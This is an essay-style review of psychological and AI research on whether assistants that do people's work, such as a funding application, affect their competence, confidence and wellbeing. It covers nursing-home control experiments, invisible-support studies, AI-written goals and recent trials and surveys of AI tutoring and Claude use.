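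Scripter, in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, distinguishes the weaker claim that automation may cause achievement gaps from the stronger claim that it may leave people with fewer chances to achieve things on balance. *Workplace automation without achievement gaps* also accepts the general concern about automation but attributes the talk of gaps to several conceptual ambiguities. Scripter's distinction matters for the applicant, who has lost one chance to achieve something but gained most of two weeks. If they spend that time improving the project, only the weaker claim is true of them. Danaher and Nyholm themselves say that arbitrary difficulty earns no extra credit and that finding an easier way can itself be an achievement. They are also writing about meaning in paid work, and many people find meaning elsewhere.

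### Needing competence, and not caring about it

Deci and Ryan's claim that everyone needs to feel competent doesn't establish that feeling competent is itself good for a person. Some philosophers do count things as part of wellbeing because they satisfy a basic need. But people also need vitamin C, and few would say that it makes a life better apart from its effects on health. If people need something, they are harmed without it. To show that feeling competent is also part of wellbeing, someone would have to argue that it is good for people even when they wouldn't be harmed by its absence. Deci and Ryan's evidence can't show this because it concerns effects on psychological health.

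Even if everyone needs to feel capable, it doesn't follow that everyone cares about mastering any particular task. Many people have no interest in writing applications, and it can sound elitist to tell them that their lives would be better if they learned. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a list theorist can reply that a theory may be both elitist and true, or can adopt a hybrid view, on which achievement benefits people only if they enjoy it or want it. The hybrid view respects the resonance constraint, the idea that something can make a person's life better only if they would have some favourable attitude to it, at least if they were rational and informed.

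The hybrid view fits how psychologists often ask about competence. A flourishing questionnaire that Weijers used in 2018 includes the statement that one is capable "in the activities that are important to me". The youth-club organiser could agree strongly while being hopeless at budgets. (Whether an assistant may press people to value a skill they don't value is a question about paternalism, and a theory of wellbeing doesn't answer it.)

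Some people also care more about what their family or community accomplishes than about what they can do alone. PsyPost's *Happiness maximization appears to be a culturally specific preference* describes research suggesting that many cultures outside the West are more cautious about pursuing personal happiness, and may give more weight to social harmony, family duty or the ability to withstand hardship. This is a problem for the view that all people really want is pleasure, but less of a problem for a list theorist, because achievement doesn't require acting alone. Suppose the members of a village association write a funding application together, and one collects the figures while another knows the funder. None of them could have written it alone, but each has a share in a real achievement. An assistant that coached every member to write a complete application would treat their cooperation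 as a weakness.

### Whether a little self-flattery is healthy

Some psychologists have argued that false confidence does more than feel good. In *Illusion and Well-Being*, Taylor and Brown (1988) reviewed evidence that most people see themselves too favourably, exaggerate how much they control, and are unrealistically optimistic about the future. They proposed that these "positive illusions" help people to be happy, care about others and do productive work. Taylor (2011) explains in *Positive Illusions* that the idea grew out of research with breast cancer patients, and that the 1988 paper examined whether the illusions were similarly useful to people who weren't facing such a threat.

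In one study Taylor and Brown cite, students took part in a group discussion and then rated themselves more favourably than observers rated them. In other studies, most people rated themselves above average on positive traits. Taylor and Brown call this logically impossible, but a few very bad drivers could lower the mean enough that most drivers were better than it. Even if most people do overrate themselves, we can't tell from such results which people do.

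Taylor and Brown's most striking evidence is that mildly depressed people, and people with low self-esteem, often judge themselves more even-handedly than others do. But they also cite an experiment in which people put into a bad mood became more realistic about how much they controlled. So low mood may cause accuracy rather than result from it, in which case an assistant could not expect to improve anyone's life by making them less accurate.

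Colvin and Block (1994), in *Do Positive Illusions Foster Mental-Health*, challenged the theory. Taylor and Brown (1994), in *Positive Illusions and Well-Being Revisited*, replied that their critics had misunderstood it. Block and Colvin (1994), in a one-page note also titled *Positive Illusions and Well-Being Revisited*, answered that the two interpretations could not be reconciled and urged readers to judge the matter for themselves.

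Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues (2019), in *Self-enhancement and psychological adjustment*, later drew on much more data, from 299 samples totaling 126,916 people. Those who saw themselves in an unrealistically positive light tended to score better on personal adjustment, which covered life satisfaction, mood and depression. The results for their relations with others were more mixed. People who overrated themselves on "agentic" traits, which include competence, struck others as more agentic but also as less warm.

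According to Replication Index, a blog on the reliability of psychological research, most studies of the benefits of positive illusions relied on people's ratings of their own wellbeing. People who overrate their abilities may also overrate their happiness, which would produce a correlation even if the illusion did them no good. Another problem arises when researchers measure illusion as how able people think they are minus how able they are. People with a high opinion of themselves tend to score higher on this measure, so a link with happiness could come from the high opinion, whether or not it is exaggerated. Humberg, Dufner and colleagues (2019), in *Is accurate, positive, or inflated self-perception most advantageous for psychological adjustment?*, describe the findings as mixed and even contradictory.

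If Taylor and Brown are right, illusions are good because of their effects, which makes them causes of wellbeing rather than parts of it. Their claim also concerns people's general outlook, which is very different from a false belief that a particular draft is ready to send. They suggest that illusions may be especially useful after negative feedback. An applicant who has just been rejected might well do better with a slightly rosy view of their prospects, but that gives an assistant no reason to have called the draft good before they sent it.

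### What is left of the second premise

Every theory of wellbeing allows that competence or self-efficacy could cause wellbeing, and experiments can test whether they do. Whether they are themselves part of wellbeing depends on the theory.

Hedonists count only the pleasure of feeling capable as part of wellbeing. Desire theorists count being capable as part of wellbeing only for people who want it, and only at the things they want to be good at. List theorists and perfectionists who treat achievement as a good can make the strongest claim, that doing difficult things well is good for anyone, whether or not they notice. They may also count accurate self-knowledge, which would include a person's belief in their own abilities when that belief is true. An unused ability is harder to place, because Bradford locates the value of achievement in exercising the will and reason. On the hybrid view,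 achievement adds to wellbeing only for people who care about it or enjoy it.

False self-efficacy has no value of its own beyond the pleasure in it under any theory except a desire theory, and then only for someone who wants the feeling and doesn't mind whether it is deserved. The theories differ most on applicants who have no interest in writing applications. A perfectionist can say that these applicants would gain something by learning to write them, though perhaps less than by running their project well. On the other views, they would gain only the benefits that the skill brought them.

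## What happens when people gain or lose control over their affairs

The most direct way to test whether competence or self-efficacy causes wellbeing is to change how much control people have, or how capable they feel, and see whether their wellbeing changes. Some of the best-known experiments to do this took place in homes for older people in the 1970s.

### The nursing-home experiment

Langer and Rodin (1976), in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged*, suspected that nursing-home residents decline partly because they have almost nothing left to decide. They picked two similar floors of a home in Hamden, Connecticut, and randomly assigned each a different treatment. The administrator told fourth-floor residents that they were responsible for their own lives, including how they arranged their rooms and spent their time. Each could choose a plant to look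 after and pick one of two evenings to watch a film. Second-floor residents heard that the staff were responsible for making them happy. They also got plants, but the nurses watered them, and the staff told them which evening their film was on.

Three weeks later, 48% of the fourth-floor residents who answered the questionnaire said they felt happier than before, compared with 25% on the second floor. Nurses judged that 93% of the fourth-floor group had improved overall and that 71% of the second-floor group had got worse. When the researchers ran a contest to guess the number of jelly beans in a jar, ten people from the fourth floor entered and one from the second.

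These are large differences for a short talk and a pot plant. But *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, in the World Database of Happiness, records a sample of only 45 and a non-response rate of 51%. More fundamentally, each treatment was given to only one floor. If a popular nurse had left the second floor that month, or a cold had gone round it, the residents' answers would look the same as if responsibility had helped those on the fourth. The experiment also changed several things at once, so we can't tell whether the choices, the plant or the encouraging speech made the difference. And the fourth-floor residents didn't report a greater increase in control than the others, though a fifth of those asked said they didn't understand what the researchers meant by "control".

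Rodin and Langer followed up after 18 months and published the results in 1977. Seven of the 47 people on the fourth floor had died (15%), against 13 of the 44 on the second floor (30%). They reported the difference as statistically significant, but the journal printed a correction in 1978 because the test had been miscalculated. With the correct calculation, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in eleven, even if all 91 residents were independent of one another, which they were not, because they shared floors and staff. The correction has had much less attention than the original claim. Harvard Magazine's *Mindfulness* (2010) still told readers that the plants and decisions had improved the residents' longevity.

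*Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence*, a later and smaller study, tested competence more directly. It compared 14 residents who heard a message about choice and responsibility, and got real opportunities to exercise them, with 14 who heard about the home's commitment to caring for them. Afterward, the first group had higher perceived competence and self-esteem. Because the study was so small, it only modestly supports the idea that having more to decide makes people feel more capable, and it doesn't show whether that feeling made their lives better.

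### When the visits stopped

Richard Schulz (1976) tried to separate control from the pleasant things that often come with it. He assigned 40 residents of a retirement home to four groups of ten and arranged for students to visit three of the groups over two months. One group decided when the student came and how long each visit lasted. A second group had visits of the same number and length, and knew in advance when they would happen, but couldn't change them. A third group had the same amount of company from students who turned up unannounced. The fourth group had no visitors.

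Residents who controlled the visits scored better on measures of health, mood and activity than those who had surprise visitors or none. But residents who only knew when to expect their visitor did about as well, so the study is weak evidence for the benefits of control itself. What helped may have been having something to look forward to, which a schedule set by someone else would also provide.

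Schulz and Hanusa (1978) checked on the residents 24, 30 and 42 months after the study ended and the students left, and found no lasting benefit. The people who had gained from the visits had declined steeply in health and zest for life, while the other residents had stayed fairly stable. Schulz and Hanusa thought the ethical problem serious enough to mention in their title. They suggested that Langer and Rodin's residents had kept their gains because they had been told they were capable of running their own lives and still had their plants and rooms afterwards, whereas Schulz's residents could credit their improvement only to a student who had since left.

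The explanation fits Bandura's observation that people gain less confidence from a success they credit to outside help, but nobody had tested it in these two homes, which differed in many other ways. Some of the decline might also be the gains wearing off. Each group started with about ten people and had fewer after three years, so one or two serious illnesses could change its average a lot.

Still, the result should worry anyone who designs help that may not last. Suppose a charity's fundraiser uses an AI assistant for every application for three years, and then the charity cancels the subscription. If the fundraiser learned what funders want and how to defend a budget during those years, much of the benefit remains. If the assistant did all of that, the fundraiser may be worse off than one who never had it, having taken on more applications than they can write and let their old contacts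 lapse. The fundraiser would do well to write one application a year with little help, or at least to keep notes on how the assistant built the last budget. There is much less reason to do this if the charity can rely on having the assistant or a replacement.

Temporary help can still be worth accepting. The residents with visitors had two better months, and a funding application written in a fortnight may pay for a year's work. Schulz and Hanusa's finding is relevant to how to end such help and whether to tell people beforehand that it will end.

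### Feeling competent and feeling well

Far more people have filled in questionnaires about competence than have taken part in experiments on it. *A Review of Self-Determination Theory's Basic Psychological Needs at Work* (Van den Broeck, Ferris and colleagues, 2016) combined 119 separate samples from 99 studies. The needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness each generally predicted wellbeing over and above the other two, as self-determination theory requires. Employees who feel effective at work tend to be more satisfied and engaged, and less burnt out.

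Slemp, Kern and colleagues (2018) used the same theory to study leaders who support autonomy, for instance by taking employees' views seriously and giving them some say in how they work. Across 83 samples totalling 32,870 people, those with such leaders reported more satisfaction of their psychological needs, greater wellbeing and less distress. If the pattern carries over to AI assistants, it favours an assistant that asks the applicant what the project is for over one that takes charge of it.

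These correlations are too consistent to be due to chance, but they have several possible explanations. Feeling competent may improve people's mood, or a good mood may make them judge their own work more kindly. Taylor and Brown's evidence that people in a bad mood rate their own control lower gives some reason to suspect the second. A well-run workplace could also cause both, by giving people jobs they can do and paying them on time. Or the correlations could come from employees who rate everything generously, as in the research on positive illusions. Van den Broeck and colleagues end with a caution about the field's measures and methods.

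Statistical controls help with some of this. Researchers can adjust for pay or personality, or measure competence in March and wellbeing in June. But they can only adjust for what they thought to measure, and something that changed in April could still affect June's answers. To find out whether making the applicant feel more competent would make them happier, someone would have to assign applicants at random to an assistant that does this and one that doesn't. (Trials of AI help have begun to do something similar for skills and confidence.)

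The correlations also concern a person's working life as a whole. An applicant may spend two weeks a year writing an application and the other fifty on work they are good at. Being bad at writing applications might make those two weeks unpleasant but have almost no effect on how competent they feel in general.

### Whether confidence comes before success or after it

Self-efficacy could also improve people's lives indirectly, by helping them succeed. Bandura thought it did, because confident people attempt harder things and persist longer. People with more self-efficacy do tend to perform better. Stajkovic and Luthans (1998) found an average correlation of .38 across 114 studies of work. But people who are good at something usually know it, so we would expect a correlation even if confidence had no effect on performance.

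Once researchers account for intelligence, personality and experience, self-efficacy adds fairly little to predictions of how well people do at work. It still helps to predict performance on simple tasks, but not on moderately or very complex ones. This resembles Bandura's expectation that beliefs would track performance less closely when the demands of a task are unclear. It also gives little reason to expect that raising someone's confidence would improve their work on a complex task such as a funding application.

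The psychologist Jeffrey Vancouver argued that confidence can make people do worse. In his theory, people compare where they are with where they want to be and work to close the gap, so someone who feels sure of success thinks the gap is small and eases off. Vancouver and colleagues (2002) tested this with a logic game in which players work out a hidden pattern from clues. They raised the self-efficacy of 43 of 87 students, and those students did worse on the next round. In a second study, with 104 students, the more confident players made more logical errors, apparently because they settled on an answer before the clues supported it.

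Bandura and Edwin Locke replied in 2003 that nine large meta-analyses supported the opposite conclusion. They also cited experiments in which researchers used false feedback to raise or lower people's confidence, and those whose confidence was raised tried harder or kept going longer. Finally, they objected that Vancouver's side often controlled for past performance, which partly reflects past confidence, so controlling for it removes some of the effect being measured.

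The two sides were partly comparing different things. Most studies that support Bandura compare confident people with unconfident ones, whereas Vancouver followed the same people from one attempt to the next to see whether they did better after feeling more confident. *Revisiting the Within-Person Self-Efficacy and Performance Relation* made the same comparison in a classroom, using exam results, and in a laboratory, using a computerised learning task. In both settings, students who did well became more confident afterwards, but greater confidence did not lead to a better performance next time.

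Sitzmann and Yeo (2013), in *A Meta‐Analytic Investigation of the Within‐Person Self‐Efficacy Domain*, pooled studies that follow people over time. People performed better when they felt more confident, with a correlation of .23, but this fell to .06, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, when Sitzmann and Yeo removed each person's steady trend. They removed it because people who practise a task tend to become both better at it and more confident, and two things that both rise over time will correlate even if neither affects the other. Past performance had a correlation of .40 with later confidence, and still about .30 with the trend removed.

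| Correlation within the same person | Before removing the trend | After removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, then performance | .23 | .06 |
| Performance, then confidence | .40 | .30 |

Bandura and Locke's objection applies here too, because confidence may cause some of the upward trend. If someone keeps practising because they believe they can learn to write budgets, their improvement over six months is partly due to that belief, and removing the trend hides the belief's effect. But the same adjustment left most of the effect of performance on confidence intact.

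For the applicant, a more important limitation is that people in these studies have already agreed to do the task. Students have to sit the exam whether or not they feel confident, but an applicant can decide not to apply, and Bandura's theory is largely about that kind of decision. Self-efficacy might therefore matter a good deal before someone starts and very little once they are working. An assistant could change the outcome by persuading a capable but timid person to apply. If it told them on the tenth day that their draft was wonderful, they might just stop revising.

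If confidence mainly follows performance, a sensible way to raise it is to help people do something well and see that they did it. In 1977, Bandura ranked people's own successes first among the sources of self-efficacy, so both sides of the dispute could recommend this.

### Help that goes unnoticed

When an assistant helps a person succeed, the help may also suggest that they couldn't have managed alone. Psychologists who study couples came across this problem while trying to explain why people who have just received help often feel no better, and sometimes feel worse, even though people who believe that others would help them if necessary tend to be healthier and less depressed.

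Bolger, Zuckerman and Kessler (2000) studied couples in which one partner was about to sit the bar exam, which American law graduates must pass to practise. Both partners kept a diary, and the researchers compared the help one reported giving with the help the other reported getting. When examinees noticed emotional support, such as comfort or reassurance, they tended to be more anxious and depressed the next day. After adjusting for whether examinees had noticed support, the researchers found that they tended to be less depressed when their partners reported giving it. The best support seemed to be the kind examinees didn't notice, which the researchers called "invisible support".

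Diary studies can't rule out that anxious people receive more comfort because they are anxious, so Bolger and Amarel (2007) ran three experiments. They told students they would have to give a speech that others would judge. In two of the experiments, another student, secretly working for the researchers, offered practical tips on preparing it. Some participants got the tips as open advice, while others heard them indirectly, in a form that didn't seem meant as help. The third experiment did the same with reassurance instead of tips. Participants who got open support became more distressed than those who got indirect support or none.

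Bolger and Amarel considered two explanations. Visible help might make people compare themselves unfavourably with the helper, or they might take it as a sign that someone thinks they can't cope. They found considerable evidence that visible help lowered people's sense of efficacy and none that it prompted the comparison. If this is right, a coach who interrupts an applicant's first paragraph with six suggestions could undermine the confidence the coaching was supposed to build.

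But Kirsch, in *Effects of social support visibility*, noticed that the visible help in these experiments may also have conveyed a negative judgement of the participant. Kirsch repeated the speech task with 73 women, added a version of visible support without the implied criticism, and measured blood pressure and heart rate. Support without the criticism calmed participants' physical response to the task, whether or not they could tell that it was support. This suggests that people are upset by being told they look as if they need help, rather than by the help itself.

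The original team tried to confirm its diary findings in a larger study, *The Effects of Daily Support Transactions During Acute Stress* (Shrout, Bolger and colleagues, 2009), which analysed diaries from 312 examinees, more than three times as many couples as before. The couples filled in their diaries twice a day, starting five weeks before the exam. This time invisible support didn't work. On mornings after a partner reported giving emotional support, examinees were slightly more depressed, anxious, angry and tired than usual, by roughly a tenth of a point on a scale from 0 to 4. Support that the examinees noticed did no clear harm and was associated with more energy the following evening.

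Shrout and colleagues first ran the old statistical model on the new data to check that their change of methods hadn't caused the difference. The invisible-support pattern was still missing. They wrote that the results led them to "back off from this simple take home message". They hadn't given up on the idea that skilful, unobtrusive help can do good, and they found signs that couples differ in how they respond to support. One weakness of the new study is that its participants were volunteers, probably in happier relationships than most. Another is that the diaries recorded support only as "yes" or "no", so anxious hovering and quietly making dinner could both count as "yes".

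Later studies are mixed. *Does support need to be seen?* (2018) combined three diary studies of 322 married couples. On days with visible support, people were more satisfied with their relationship but also more anxious. Invisible support had no effect on the same day, but people were more satisfied with their relationship the next day. Lichtman, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Can’t you see I’m trying to help?*, followed people with type 1 diabetes and found no overall effect of visibility on their blood glucose. In *Positive and negative adjustment in couples undergoing infertility treatment*, people who received more support were less depressed and had a stronger sense of purpose, with no sign of harm. The review *Visible and Invisible Social Support* nevertheless treats invisible support as often the more beneficial kind, and examines when people need it. That seems to give the original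 finding a little too much weight, given the results when its discoverers repeated the study.

Maisel and Gable (2009) offer what may be a better explanation, which is that support helps when it responds to what the person needs. They asked 67 couples to report daily on the support they gave and received. Both visible and invisible support went with less sadness and anxiety, but only when it was responsive. An applicant who is stuck on the budget and gets a lecture on finding their voice has received visible support of a useless kind, and hiding it wouldn't improve it. (An assistant that hid its help to protect the applicant's confidence would also raise the question of manipulation.)

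Most of this research is about comfort from a partner, while the applicant mostly wants practical help from software. Shrout and colleagues' results for practical support are therefore the most relevant, and they are fairly reassuring. Examinees who received practical help felt more energetic that evening, but more anxious the evening after. They were also less depressed on days when their partners reported giving it. An applicant who asks an assistant to check the figures has also already decided that they want help, so they may have less reason to feel insulted by the answer than a student who gets unrequested advice on a speech from a stranger.

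## How help from AI changes results, skills and confidence

The third premise is that assistants affect competence or self-efficacy in ways the finished work does not show. A funder who reads a good application can't tell whether its author could write another without help, or believes they could. To find out, researchers have to judge the work, test what the person can do without the assistant, and ask how confident they feel and how much the work feels like their own. Few studies do all of this, and a finding about one outcome can't be assumed to hold for the others, because skill and confidence may change independently.

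### Better goals that people act on less

Chi and colleagues, who found that people felt less ownership of goals an AI had written for them, also measured how good the goals were and what people did about them. Some participants read a paragraph about "SMART" goals (specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound) and then wrote their own. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote SMART goals for the rest. The researchers registered their predictions in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

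The AI's goals were much better in form. A second AI model scored every goal out of five on the SMART criteria, and the AI's goals averaged 4.69, compared with 3.70 for people's own. Human raters who judged 90 of the goals found a similar gap. But participants were less committed to the AI's goals, at 4.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with just over 6 for people who had written their own. They also agreed less that the goals reflected what they truly wanted. Chi and colleagues had predicted that clearer goals would leave people at least as confident of achieving them, but people given the AI's goals were less confident.

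Two weeks later, 332 of the 470 participants came back, in about equal numbers from each group. Those who had written their own goals remembered them better, even though the AI's goals contained more numbers and deadlines to remember. They were also more likely to say they had taken at least one concrete step towards two or more of their three goals (72.8%, compared with 46.6% of those with AI-written goals).

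Chi and colleagues attribute much of this to ownership. They used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the difference between two groups disappears after accounting for another factor on which they differ. Ownership accounted for the whole loss of confidence and about a third of the gap in action. The SMART scores explained none of the gap in commitment or confidence. Participants rated their ownership before they had a chance to act, so failing to act can't have caused the low ratings. But the estimate for action is imprecise enough that the data are compatible with an effect close to zero.

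The experiment can't rule out another explanation, which is that the AI may have given people the wrong goals. People who wrote their own goals could choose any part of their lives, while the AI had only a person's reflection on the past year, prompted by questions that avoided the subject of goals. Someone who wrote about a difficult house move might have received three goals about budgeting when they wanted to learn the cello. That person would feel little ownership of the goals and do little about them, mainly because the goals didn't match what they wanted. A better test of authorship would let everyone choose their aims and then vary whether the person or the AI puts them into words.

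The measure of action also has problems. It relies on what participants said they had done, and more actions count as a step towards a vague goal than towards a precise one. Two weeks may also have been too short for people to accept a goal that somebody else suggested.

#### People who doubt themselves

Before the experiment, participants filled in a questionnaire about their general self-efficacy (the kind of measure Bandura considered uninformative). Those with low scores lost more of their sense of ownership when the AI wrote their goals. The resulting loss of commitment was about 55% larger for people well below the average than for people well above it, although both groups lost a good deal. Confidence about the goals themselves fell by roughly the same amount whatever people's general self-efficacy.

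Chi and colleagues find this troubling because people with low self-efficacy are the most likely to ask an AI for help, a claim they base on earlier research and did not test themselves. If they are right, the applicant who calls themselves hopeless at applications most wants a finished draft, and getting one may also do the most damage to their attachment to the project. But the difference between people was modest, since adding general self-efficacy to the analysis in this way explained only another 1.5% of the variation in ownership.

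#### Goals and applications

Goals are unusual things to delegate because they are useless unless the person acts on them, whereas an email only needs to be read. Chi and colleagues report that AI help with writing reduced people's sense of ownership by only about 0.2 standard deviations in earlier work by Draxler and colleagues (2024), compared with almost 1.4 in the goals experiment. They also cite Joshi and Vogel (2025), who found that people felt more ownership of AI-assisted stories when they had to write longer prompts.

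In a funding application, the section on the charity's legal status is like an email, and nobody needs to feel attached to it. The section on what the project will do is closer to a set of goals, since the applicant will have to spend a year carrying it out if it is funded. The experiment gives an assistant some reason to ask the applicant what should go into the project section before drafting it, and very little reason to hold back from drafting the rest.

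Chi and colleagues recommend that people write the first draft and AI tools revise it, but they haven't tested this. Two studies they discuss, by Schimpf and colleagues (2026), suggest that this approach may not be enough. In one, chatbots that guided people through setting their own goals improved the goals but did not increase commitment. In the other, people with an AI career coach made more progress in two weeks than people with no support, but no more than people who answered similar questions on a written form. A good list of questions might give an applicant much of the benefit of coaching.

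### What people can do without the assistant

In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a lawyer in Israel who saves time by having AI review contracts asks, "am I losing my ability to read by myself?" The lawyer can't easily find out while still relying on AI to read the contracts. Researchers can check for such a loss by letting one group use an assistant and then testing everyone without it.

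*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment with 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers. They had to complete two short tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that was new to them. Half could ask an AI assistant for anything, including the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, against 67% for those who had worked alone. The group with the assistant had finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

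The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code doesn't work. Debugging skill matters even to a programmer who plans to use AI for the rest of their career, because somebody has to notice when the AI's code is wrong. How well people work with AI therefore depends partly on what they can do without it. Similarly, an applicant who has never built a budget may not notice that the assistant has left out employer's pension contributions.

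Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how the programmers used the assistant. Those who had it write everything tended to score below 40%. Those who asked it about concepts and wrote the code themselves, or who had it write code and then questioned it until they understood, tended to score 65% or more. This is weak evidence for any particular way of working, because only a handful of people followed each pattern and they chose it themselves. The more curious programmers may have both asked better questions and learned more. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, and a programmer who scored poorly might soon catch up by continuing to use Trio at work.

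An earlier, larger experiment had already found a loss of this kind and a way to avoid it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practising maths. Some used an ordinary chat version of GPT-4. Others used a tutoring version that had hints from teachers and instructions not to give away answers. The rest had only their books and notes. Students with the ordinary version scored 48% better on the practice problems than those with only books and notes, and students with the tutoring version scored 127% better.

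The students then took an exam without AI. Those who had practised with the ordinary version scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI, while those who had practised with the tutoring version scored about the same as those who had never had it. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have judged both versions a success, so this is strong evidence for the third premise. The results are also slightly disappointing for AI tutoring, since a very large improvement in practice led to no clear improvement in the exam.

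GPT-4 is now an old model, and in this experiment the ordinary version got the problems right only about half the time. Current models would make far fewer mistakes. We can't tell from this experiment whether that would make the harm smaller, because students would be learning from correct explanations, or larger, because students who trust every answer have no reason to work through any of them.

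#### When AI help improves skill

The experiment closest to the applicant's case had a better outcome. In *Learning Not Cheating*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) had people practise writing cover letters with or without an AI writing tool, then tested their writing without it. Those who had practised with AI improved more, despite putting in less effort, although other people had predicted that it would impair learning.

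The likely reason is that the AI showed them what a good letter looks like. In a further experiment, people who only saw an AI-written example, and couldn't edit it, did about as well as people who had used the tool. This fits Bandura's view that people can learn from watching others. It also makes the difference between writing for an applicant and coaching them less clear, because an applicant who writes a rough case for the project and then reads the assistant's version may learn a good deal in ten minutes. But a cover letter is short and follows a familiar pattern. Reading a good application would probably teach less about deciding what a project should achieve.

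Two large 2026 trials of AI tutors had opposite results. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) found that eight weeks of teacher-led use of the company's Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than students there typically gain in a year. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu et al., 2026) studied courses taught by 30 instructors at a US university. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

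These trials differ in the students' age, the subjects, the country and the tutor, so we can't say which difference mattered. The teacher's role may have mattered, because in Sierra Leone the teacher led the students' use of the tutor. Students given only access to a tutor must decide for themselves when to ask it for help, and a tired student with an essay due may decide badly. The trials also measured different things, and a final grade often includes coursework as well as exams, so a lower grade needn't mean that students could do less on their own.

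Stronger students gained most in Sierra Leone. If that is common, a tutor could raise average competence while helping struggling students least. Similarly, Chi and colleagues found that AI-written goals harmed self-doubting people the most. An assistant therefore can't infer from an average gain what its help will do for the person it is talking to.

### Confidence with help and without it

Help from AI can make people overconfident as well as less confident. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2026), in *AI Makes You Smarter But None the Wiser*, gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test and let them use ChatGPT. The participants scored about three points higher than people who had done the same problems unaided in earlier research. But they overestimated their scores by about four points, and those who knew more about AI tended to judge their scores less accurately.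 People often overrate themselves without AI too, so the four points are not all due to ChatGPT.

At first this seems to conflict with Chi and colleagues' finding that AI-written goals lowered confidence. The two groups were judging different things, however. Fernandes and colleagues asked people how well they had just done with an assistant, while Chi and colleagues asked how likely people were to achieve something that they would have to do themselves. An applicant can easily make both mistakes at once, by thinking that the application is better than it is and that they couldn't have written a decent one alone. (An assistant that flattered the applicant would make the first mistake worse.)

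Bastani and colleagues also asked students how they thought they had done. Students who had practised with the ordinary version of GPT-4 didn't realise that they had learned less. Students who had used the tutoring version thought they had done better in the exam than the others, although they hadn't. So even an assistant that doesn't harm people's skills may make them overestimate those skills, which makes asking users whether they have learned something a less reliable way to judge an assistant.

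Unrequested help may also lower people's confidence. In *Proactive AI Adoption Can Be Threatening*, Harari and Amir (2025) ran two experiments in which 761 people imagined getting help at work, either with or without asking for it. People felt that unrequested help called their competence into question more, and they were less willing to accept it or to use the assistant again. In the experiment that compared an AI with a human colleague, people found the AI's help more threatening.

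The participants only imagined these situations, and people may be less sensitive when they have a deadline. But Bolger and Amarel found something similar with students preparing a speech, who became more distressed when a stranger openly offered advice. This suggests that an assistant asked to check a budget should be somewhat cautious about rewriting the project summary as well. It should also be cautious about responding with a lesson when asked to write the summary, since a lesson can be unrequested help too.

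### Six months of Claude users

The experiments cover a few minutes or weeks of AI use. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) followed people for longer but did not assign anyone to use AI or go without it. *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company surveyed 2,192 users in March 2026 and 624 of them again in September, and compared their answers with records of how they used Claude. The survey covered life satisfaction, self-knowledge, relationships and capability, meaning how capable people felt.

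Felt capability was the only one of the four to fall significantly. Among the 624 people who answered twice, it dropped from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale, according to *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. The scale consisted of four statements about taking on bigger challenges than a year earlier, building new knowledge and skills, being confident in the quality of one's work, and working well with others. Agreement fell most, by 0.12 points, on building new knowledge and skills. Anthropic suggests that people may have felt they were improving more slowly, though people can feel this without becoming less capable.

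Among people aged 18 to 24, felt capability fell by 0.27 points. Most accounts, including Faisal's account and Zhang's *用了 AI 之后，我变得不幸福了* (2026), give this as the fall on the whole scale, but 凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026) gives it as the fall on the single statement about new knowledge and skills. The whole scale is almost certainly right, because all of these accounts describe the fall as three times the average. The average fall was 0.09 points on the whole scale, and three times that is 0.27. On the single statement it was 0.12, which would make the fall 0.36.

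Changes in how much people used Claude did not explain the fall. If anything, 凤凰网 reports, people whose use increased came to feel slightly more capable. This is evidence against the idea that each extra hour with an assistant slightly lowers confidence. AI could still have contributed to the fall, because Anthropic's records cover only Claude, and people who used it less might have switched to ChatGPT. People might also feel less capable because AI can now do what they trained for, however much they use it themselves. Many young people also start a course or a job in September, which can make them feel less capable for a while.

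Critics have also questioned the survey. Faisal reports that Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers University, told Al Jazeera that it would have been "fairly easy to employ psychometrically validated measures", questions that earlier research had shown to measure what they are supposed to. Anthropic wrote its own questions, and answers to those on the same scale agreed with one another only moderately well, which makes a change of 0.09 points harder to interpret. Allem also doubted whether the results would apply to others. Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, pointed out Anthropic's conflict of interest but thought the findings matched what he had seen.

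Only 28% of the people surveyed in March answered again in September. The fall was measured in the same 624 people, so it can't simply be an effect of who dropped out. But those who dropped out may have changed differently. Users who felt that Claude was making them worse at their jobs might have cancelled their subscriptions and ignored the second survey, in which case the true fall would be larger. Or the busiest and most confident users might not have had time to answer, in which case it could be smaller.

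#### Skills that people gained and lost

Anthropic also interviewed 535 of the users about their skills, and the answers were mostly positive. Zhang reports that 61% mentioned a skill that had improved and 44% a new one, while 29% had handed a skill over to AI and 15% mentioned a skill that had declined. A quarter of people aged 18 to 24 mentioned a decline, compared with 7% of those aged 45 and over. Older users had years of practice before AI arrived, so skipping some now may affect their skills less.

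Many of the gains would disappear if people lost access to the assistant. Anthropic judged that 69% of the new skills people described depended on AI, as did 39% of the improvements to skills they already had. Someone who can now build an app with Claude has made a real gain in what they can do with help, but that isn't the same as learning to program. A beginner can gain a skill from using an assistant for a task, while an expert who uses it for the same task can lose one. In 31% of the 125 mentions of writing code line by line, people described it as a skill they had gained, in 32% as one they had handed over and in 17% as one that was declining.

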